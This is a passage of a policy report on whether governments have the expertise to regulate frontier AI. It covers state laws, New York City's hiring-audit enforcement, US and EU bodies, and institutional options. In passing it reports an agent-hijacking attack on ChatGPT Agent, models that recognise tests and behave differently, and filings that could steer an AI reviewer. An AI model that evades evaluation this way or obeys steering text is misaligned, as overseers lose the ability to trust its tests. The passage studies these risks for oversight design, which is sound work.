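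The shutdown power would require even more of the state. Someone would have to decide within hours whether a model was dangerous enough to switch off, and a mistake either way could do serious harm. Emergency officials know how to act that quickly and verifiers might know the model, so the state would need a rehearsed way for them to work together. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and a new governor will decide how much of this to pursue.

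### Illinois: audits without an agreed test

Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, so Illinois had no enforcement record by December 2026. From 2028, the law will require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year. Illinois will rely mainly on auditors from outside the government for expertise, and how well this works will depend on who picks and pays them and on whether anyone repeats part of their work.

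The delay until 2028 is useful because, if California keeps to its deadlines, Illinois will be able to see California's criteria for verifiers and its registry of auditors before the first audits are due. Illinois officials could copy the better parts, as small motor vehicle departments copied model rules for driverless cars.

California, New York and Illinois can also let a developer follow a federal standard instead of the state's if the federal one is substantially equivalent or stricter, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). In California and New York this covers only incident reporting, while in Illinois it also covers safety frameworks and audits. No federal incident-reporting standard of this kind existed when Davis Polk reviewed the laws. If one is adopted, each state will need someone who can compare its technical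 requirements with the state's line by line to judge whether they are equivalent.

### How New York City enforced its hiring-algorithm law

New York City's Local Law 144 has been in force long enough for outsiders to check its results. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes the law, passed in 2021, as the first in the nation to regulate automated tools for employment decisions. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which otherwise deals with matters like sick leave and deceptive shops, began enforcing it in July 2023.

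Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks job candidates. An employer may use it only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex and ethnic group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most often selected group. Suppose a tool passes 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.21 ÷ 0.30, or 0.7. US federal guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish the 0.7 and still comply.

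Much of the enforcement is therefore simple, because an inspector can open a company's website and look for the audit and the notice. It is harder to know whether the company needed them. The department's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule human judgement, and it is the employer who knows how the score is used. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, student investigators checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The others might have been breaking the law, using no such tool, or using one that they had decided was outside the rules, and nobody could tell which from a website.

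The State Comptroller's audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (December 2025), found the department's work ineffective. The department waited for complaints and received two in about two years, probably because rejected applicants seldom know that software scored them. Some complaints may also have failed to get through, since 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools never reached the department.

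The department reviewed the websites of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same websites and found at least 17 potential cases. The department lacked the technical expertise to evaluate the tools, and the auditors found that it had not consulted the city's technology office, though it could have.

Some of those 17 potential cases might have had an innocent explanation. Still, the Comptroller's staff, who were auditors rather than machine-learning engineers, found more because they looked more carefully at documents that anybody can read. Technical expertise would have helped the department with the harder question of which tools the law covers, but its worst failures were a helpline that didn't pass on calls and a review that missed problems visible in the documents. This suggests that hiring a few engineers would not be enough to fix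 such an agency.

The city has begun rebuilding its enforcement since the audit, according to Braidwood (2026) in *New York AI laws, the working playbook for April 2026*. Braidwood runs a company that sells compliance services and so stands to benefit if employers expect stricter inspections.

### The federal centre and the export-control office

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of NIST, which also assesses voting-machine laboratories. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. It writes guidance and tests models, but has no power to make companies submit models or to block a release.

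The centre's staff have shown that they can find security flaws a developer missed. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that they had discovered two in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with a trick that hijacked the agent could take control about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Few of the other bodies in this chapter have had a chance to judge a firm's evidence independently in this way.

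The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has been small for a national body. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million a year, according to StateScoop, but it would also override state AI laws. The White House's AI Action Plan also calls for a new centre for sharing information on AI threats, which would link the Center for AI Standards and Innovation with the National Cyber Director's office, according to the law firm Mintz (2026).

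In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which the government could see top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on what may leave the country, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The department let them return on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of its next model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that these actions amount to licensing in practice.

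The Commerce Department has both the government's best-known testers of AI models and a power strong enough to take a model off the market. Export-control officials have mostly decided who may buy chips, machine tools and other goods with military uses, while the testers publish methods and rely on persuasion. A decision to withdraw a model ought to rest on the testers' findings. The Information reported that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information on the voluntary framework. Outsiders therefore can't learn how many specialists examine a model in those 30 days, which tests they run or what result would lead to a ban, whereas an aircraft maker can read the standard its software has to meet.

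### The European Union

On paper, the EU has built more capacity than any American state. The European Commission created its AI Office in 2024, and the AI Act makes the office responsible for general-purpose models like those behind chatbots. The Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

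Unlike DIGIT, the Commission may demand documents, require access to a model and run its own evaluation, or appoint independent experts to run one. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help on risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The regulator chooses and pays these outside specialists, which removes the conflict of interest that undermined Gujarat's pollution audits. The Commission's AI Office has more than 125 staff, but only some of them assess models, as the office also promotes AI research and investment.

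A scientific panel of independent experts supports the office. The Commission planned for 60 members, with renewable two-year terms. The rules bar people with financial ties to AI developers, which protects the panel's independence but also excludes many of the people who know the newest models best. The panel can send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a serious risk across the EU, which gives outside scientists a formal way to start an inquiry. Florida's hurricane panel does not need this because modellers come to it every two years, but in AI the first sign of trouble may well come from a researcher outside the company and the government.

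National authorities are responsible for the rest, including AI used in hiring, credit and medical devices. The AI Act requires each country to give its authorities enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, data, cybersecurity and fundamental rights, and to report on their resources to the Commission every two years. New York's RAISE Act has no such requirement.

A legal duty to be competent doesn't guarantee that an authority has engineers. Countries had until August 2025 to name their authorities, and many missed the deadline. Spain created a new agency for AI, while Germany's government chose its network regulator, which already supervises telecoms and energy companies. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Most of these authorities therefore had little to enforce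 by December 2026 and have gained at least a year to recruit. Smaller countries can also call on the scientific panel's experts for enforcement work, possibly for a fee. This helps a national authority with two or three AI specialists, provided one of them can tell when a case needs outside help.

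## How is frontier AI different from the technologies these agencies learned to regulate?

The agencies in the earlier chapters learned their methods by regulating aircraft, cars, voting machines, insurance formulas and hurricane models. Frontier AI changes faster than any of these and is harder to measure. A few companies hold most of the knowledge about it, and its worst possible failures have not happened yet. It can also do some of a regulator's work.

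### Pace

Segreto's *The Release Clock* counted the flagship models that seven large AI labs released. The average gap between releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026.

Regulators work on a different timescale, and 180 days would be quick for an agency to write a set of rules. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July 2026, would give a federal official that long to write each of three sets, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

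| Task | Time | Flagship AI models in that time, at one every 8 days |
|---|---|---|
| Write the FRONTIER Act's three sets of rules | 180 days | About 23 |
| Take California's latest driverless-car rules from draft to adoption | 20 months | About 76 |
| Get from new voting-machine guidelines to the first certified system | 53 months | About 200 |
| Replace DO-178B with DO-178C | 19 years | About 870 |

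The last column exaggerates the problem somewhat. It combines releases from all seven labs, so each lab releases a flagship about every eight weeks. DO-178B was also used on new aircraft for 19 years without a revision, because it governs how developers work rather than what they build. A standard for how AI companies develop and test models could also last through many releases.

Reviewing individual models is more difficult. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed that companies submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release. With a new flagship model every 8 days, an office that spent 30 days on each would have about four reviews under way at any time. The FAA, by contrast, usually has years to examine a new airliner.

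Frequent releases can also hide large changes. *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, by the research group Epoch AI, found that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 were both major leaps over the previous generation. Some people were still disappointed by GPT-5 because so many other models had come out in between. An agency that examines only what has changed since the last version, as Florida's auditors mostly do with an established hurricane model, could approve a dozen small changes that add up to a large one. To avoid this, it would have to compare each model with the last one it examined in full.

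### Measurement

Nobody has a test that separates safe AI models from unsafe ones the way stopping distance does for brakes. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (July 2026), three specialists, including former AI chiefs at the National Security Agency and NIST, see "no settled science of frontier assessment" and point to three weaknesses: benchmarks saturate as models near the maximum score, results carry uncertainty that testers don't report, and a certificate issued on one day can't cover later changes to the system.

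A benchmark saturates when the best models score close to the maximum, so it can no longer show how much stronger the next model is. This matters a great deal for tests of dangerous abilities, such as planning a cyberattack, because they reassure officials only while models fail them. Once a model passes, its developer has to argue that safeguards will stop people from using the ability, which is a much harder claim to check.

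The unreported uncertainty can be large. Suppose a model answers 60% of 50 questions correctly on a test of biological weapons knowledge, and its developer has promised to add extra safeguards at 70%. With so few questions, the 95% range for the model's true score runs from about 46% to 74%, so the developer can't tell whether the true score has reached 70%. An insurance reviewer who has learned to ask for a standard error could catch this without knowing any biology.

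Insurance reviewers have never had to deal with models that behave differently when they are being tested. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that some models can tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour in response, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

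An AI model may come out of training behaving differently when it is being tested, without anybody having written that behaviour. Volkswagen's diesel cars also behaved differently under test, because their software recognised an emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only then. But Volkswagen's engineers had written that software on purpose, so an investigator could find it in the code and drive the cars on ordinary roads to see the difference.

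It also undermines the 3/T rule, which assumes that a product behaves the same way in tests as in use. As an invented example, suppose a model does something dangerous in one in 1,000 real sessions but never when it recognises a test. If it recognised no tests, 3,000 test sessions would have a 95% chance of exposing the behaviour. If it recognised nine tests in ten, only about 300 of those sessions could expose the behaviour, and the chance would drop to 26%. If it recognised every test, no number of test sessions would expose it.

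Testers can try to make their tests more like ordinary use, but they can't easily tell how well they have succeeded. Evidence from after release therefore matters more for AI than for aircraft software. One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma*, a summary of the same international report, describes an "evaluation gap", in which tests before release often fail to predict what a system will do once millions of people use it. Nevada's engineers inspect slot machines on the casino floor after approving them, and an AI office would need to make similar checks after release.

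### Concentration

Outsiders can find out less about frontier AI without a company's permission than they can about earlier regulated technologies. A Nevada engineer can walk into a casino and open a machine, and a pollution inspector can sample a chimney. To test an unreleased AI model, an outsider needs access that, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article, companies currently grant at their own discretion, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. Regulators have dealt with concentrated industries before, since only a few companies build large airliners and the FAA relies heavily on their engineers.

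Even a tester with good access may not be able to share its evidence. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Globaia, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. Florida also keeps modellers' secrets from the public, but its hurricane panel sees them before it votes.

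The companies also have the engineers and computing power that regulators need. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) uses about $1 million a year as a benchmark for hiring a high-quality AI engineer, roughly five times the top of the standard federal pay scale. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, says that testers will probably need to rent cloud computing, and that the main American providers are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which also sell AI products that need oversight.

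But concentration also makes the regulator's job smaller. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said the act focuses only on a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Gujarat's pollution regulator, by comparison, had to watch hundreds of plants. An AI office with 30 specialists could assign five to each of six developers and keep them there long enough to learn whose word to trust, as Downer recommends. Developers may also help police each other. Thomas argues that each wants its rivals examined, because the same rule costs some companies more than others.

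This advantage is temporary. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads these "open-weight" models can run or modify them. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average, according to Epoch AI. So if a regulator finds that a closed model has a dangerous ability, it may have only a few months before people can download a model with a similar ability, and nobody can recall the copies they download.

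To address this, Thomas proposes making the companies that host open-weight models responsible for them and keeping a public register of models that have passed safety tests. These measures could cover most business use, but Thomas concedes that no scheme would stop a determined individual from accessing a foreign model.

### Learning from failures

Aircraft and car regulators learned a great deal from accidents. In California, even the minor collisions that companies reported gave the DMV a reason to look into hard braking.

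The harms that worry AI legislators most are much rarer, and some would have no precedent. If nobody has recorded an AI failure large enough to count as a catastrophe under New York's law in the 45 months since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the 3/T rule shows with 95% confidence only that such failures happen less than about once every 15 months. Nobody would accept that rate as safe. The evidence is weaker still for the models of 2026, because they differ from those of 2023.

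Anderson-Samways and colleagues suggest that AI regulators could also look to the Environmental Protection Agency for methods. The experts they interviewed said that many of the agency's rules, such as those on pollutants that may cause cancer, deal with highly uncertain or infrequent risks. The agency can't wait decades to see how many people develop cancer, so it also uses evidence from animals given large doses to estimate the effect of small doses on people. An AI office could similarly test whether a system has the abilities it would need to cause a catastrophe. But there is no accepted way to estimate the probability of disaster from a test score, as there is in toxicology for estimating the effect of a small dose from that of a large one.

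Florida's hurricane modellers can simulate 10,000 years of storms, including kinds that hardly anyone has seen, because they have more than a century of records and know how wind behaves. A simulated AI catastrophe would instead rest on modellers' guesses about what AI models and people might do.

AI regulators do have near misses to learn from, such as the July hack by OpenAI's agents. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that by September Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were citing several "recent incidents" of this kind. The agents' logs from such incidents could be as useful to an investigator as a flight recorder. Whether regulators receive them depends partly on how the law defines an incident. The FRONTIER Act, as Trahan's office summarises it, counts any "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident, whereas New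 York counts one only if somebody dies or is hurt. If the bill's text matches the summary, a federal office would receive reports of losses of control that hurt nobody, which New York's office would not.

The same international report describes a dilemma. Officials who act early may act on weak evidence, but if they wait for better evidence, it may arrive only after everybody is using the technology. Aviation regulators had the same choice in principle, but their mistakes usually affected one type of aircraft at a time, and they could ground it.

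### Can AI do some of the regulator's work?

Officials who are short of time and specialists might hand some of the reading to AI. In a 2025 essay in The Regulatory Review, Nay and Paredes propose that AI agents make a first assessment of permit and licence applications and leave the difficult questions to people. They also want an agency's lawyers and AI engineers to check systematically, on a large enough sample, how well a model interprets the rules before the agency relies on it. That is good advice, but the essay describes no trial, so it is not evidence that the approach works.

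An agency could get evidence fairly cheaply from cases that people have already reviewed. For example, New York City could run an AI tool on the company websites that both its own inspectors and the state's auditors checked for breaches of the hiring-algorithm law, and see whether the tool's results are closer to the auditors' or the inspectors'.

An agency that uses a tool to screen safety documents would need to count both the flawed documents the tool misses and the sound ones it flags. Suppose 10 of 200 documents have a serious gap, and the tool flags 80% of those 10 and 10% of the rest. Staff would then read 27 documents instead of 200, but two with serious gaps would go unread. The agency can learn that the tool misses a fifth of the flawed documents only if people also read some of the documents it passed.

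The saving depends on how much an agency has to read. Insurance and motor vehicle departments receive a lot of paperwork. DIGIT, New York's AI office, will get perhaps two dozen quarterly risk summaries a year if six developers register. One person can read those, but the office is short of people who can judge them.

AI may help more with testing models, because machines can check some of the results. An AI agent can try thousands of ways to break a model's safeguards, and a program can often record whether each attempt worked, so a small team could test many more attacks. The team would still depend on the developer for access, and someone would have to decide which kinds of attack to try and how serious each successful one is.

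The most capable tools come from the companies under supervision, which creates several problems:

- A model might judge its own maker's filing leniently, whether or not anyone intended this.
- One developer's trade secrets could end up on a rival's servers.
- A filing might contain text, accidental or deliberate, that steers the model reading it.
- The tool might disappear. An agency that had built its reviews on Fable 5 or Mythos 5, which Claims Journal (2026) names as the Anthropic models disabled under June's export controls, would have had to stop for almost three weeks.

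The AI Now Institute describes a similar conflict at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), where consulting firms worked for both the regulator and the industry at the same time.

Running an open-weight model on the agency's own computers would avoid most of these problems. The filings would stay in the building, and no company could withdraw the model. If such models are only about four months behind the frontier, the agency would lose little by using one, at least for reading documents. The agency could also plant errors in a few documents and compare how several companies' models handle them. Both approaches require at least one staff member who knows how to set them up, so the agency would still need in-house expertise.

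### The case for a new specialist body

People who agree about these difficulties still disagree about which part of government should be responsible for oversight. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made an early argument for a new body in *The case for a federal robotics commission*, published by Brookings in 2014. He began with the Toyota investigation, for which NHTSA had to borrow NASA's engineers, and argued that the government couldn't do this every time.

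His other examples were avoidable mistakes that agencies made on their own. Nevada's legislature defined an autonomous vehicle so broadly in 2011 that the law covered ordinary cars with automatic crash avoidance, and it had to redefine the term. The Federal Communications Commission had spent ten years considering radios that choose their own frequencies and was still taking comments. According to some critics, the FDA had approved surgical robots too quickly because it treated them as a variant of keyhole surgery.

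Calo's proposed commission would start with a handful of engineers and experts in law and policy. It would advise other agencies, legislators and courts but would not write rules. Calo considered giving the job to an existing body such as NIST, but thought it would be awkward for an office that advises on standards to take on such a broad advisory role. The strongest part of the argument is that a group that sees driverless cars, drones and trading software can notice what they have in common, while separate agencies each have to learn from scratch.

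Reason's reply to Calo, *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?*, doubts, based on bureaucratic precedents, that his good intentions for an advisory body would hold. Calo had given that suspicion some support by describing the commission as the "kernel" of an agency that might eventually regulate robotics "in earnest". People who want a regulator may see this as a point in the commission's favour.

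Later proposals go much further and would have an agency approve AI models before release, as the FDA approves drugs. *Certified Safe* (2024) recommends seriously considering such a regime. According to AI Now's analysis, the FDA is strong because companies can't market a drug without its approval, so it doesn't have to win a lawsuit to keep a drug off the market. A fine, by contrast, may be little more than a routine expense for the largest AI companies.

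The best reply is that the FDA's power depends on a test. Drug companies run clinical trials, which compare patients who take a drug with similar patients who don't, and the FDA's staff know how to interpret the results. An AI agency with that power but no agreed test would have to approve nearly everything or block models on instinct. *Certified Safe* partly accepts this, since it lists groundwork that governments should do before applying approval rules to frontier models.

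Another objection to a new independent agency is that it could take years to set up. Thomas thinks it would be the cleanest option, but also the slow one and the hardest to get through Congress. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules, according to Forkast. That would keep AI from outpacing the agency if developers abroad paused too. The bill tells the government to seek international agreements, but in July a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot already rivalled more expensive American ones, according to Claims Journal.

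### The case for existing agencies with shared experts

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) urged Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI, and to rely instead on existing regulators that know their subject and on industry-led standards. The argument is strong for AI products with a particular use. The FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI by 2024, and judging whether one of them reads an X-ray correctly takes people who understand X-rays. A general AI agency would have to hire doctors, pilots and actuaries, or overrule people who know more than it does.

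Agencies could share the AI specialists they lack. Representative Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's main sponsor, has favoured having the Center for AI Standards and Innovation build testing tools for agencies like the FAA and FDA to use in their own fields. This resembles the NAIC's pooled review of insurance models, and it likewise requires each agency to keep someone who can understand what the shared team sends.

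But no existing agency specializes in the dangers that the new state laws target, which are a model's abilities to help with a bioweapon, break into computers or deceive its developer. A model also acquires these abilities before anyone decides how to use it, so an agency that regulates uses would address them late. Those who want existing agencies to regulate AI therefore still have to pick one for general-purpose models, and the candidates are weak. Thomas notes that the Securities and Exchange Commission knows how to supervise industry bodies but not how to test a model for cyber or biological threats. The Energy Department lacks a regulatory culture, and the Commerce Department tends to favour industry.

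A different bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department handles emergencies, but it would need specialists to tell it when a model was causing one.

### An industry body under federal supervision

The plan that got furthest inside the Trump administration in 2026 adopts neither answer. Hassabis proposed an industry-funded body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers and is overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar plan.

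The main attraction of a supervised industry body is that it could hire engineers more easily than a government agency. Congress could in theory let an agency pay its engineers $1 million a year, but Thomas points out that it never has, while it has repeatedly set up supervised industry bodies in fields like finance and electricity. Thomas would give independent members a majority on the board and fund the body through a charge on computing providers, so that no developer could threaten its budget.

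Critics worry about capture. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares the plan with credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the firms whose investments they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. The article calls for keeping industry money entirely out of the writing of standards. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports the fear that complicated certification would entrench the largest companies, which already have the lawyers and technical staff to get through it. Thomas's charge on computing providers only partly answers these worries, since Google is both a major provider and a leading developer.

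*Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*, an undated article in The Information, reports that a draft order for a new AI regulator circulated inside the administration and then stalled.

Thomas would build the supervising agency around the model testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the June draft of Obernolte's bill also relied on the Center. The July version gives its duties to a new Under Secretary of Commerce and doesn't mention the Center, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The essay adds that two of the Center's senior figures, Chris Fall and Paul Christiano, had just left, and expresses doubt that a new office in the same department would do better.
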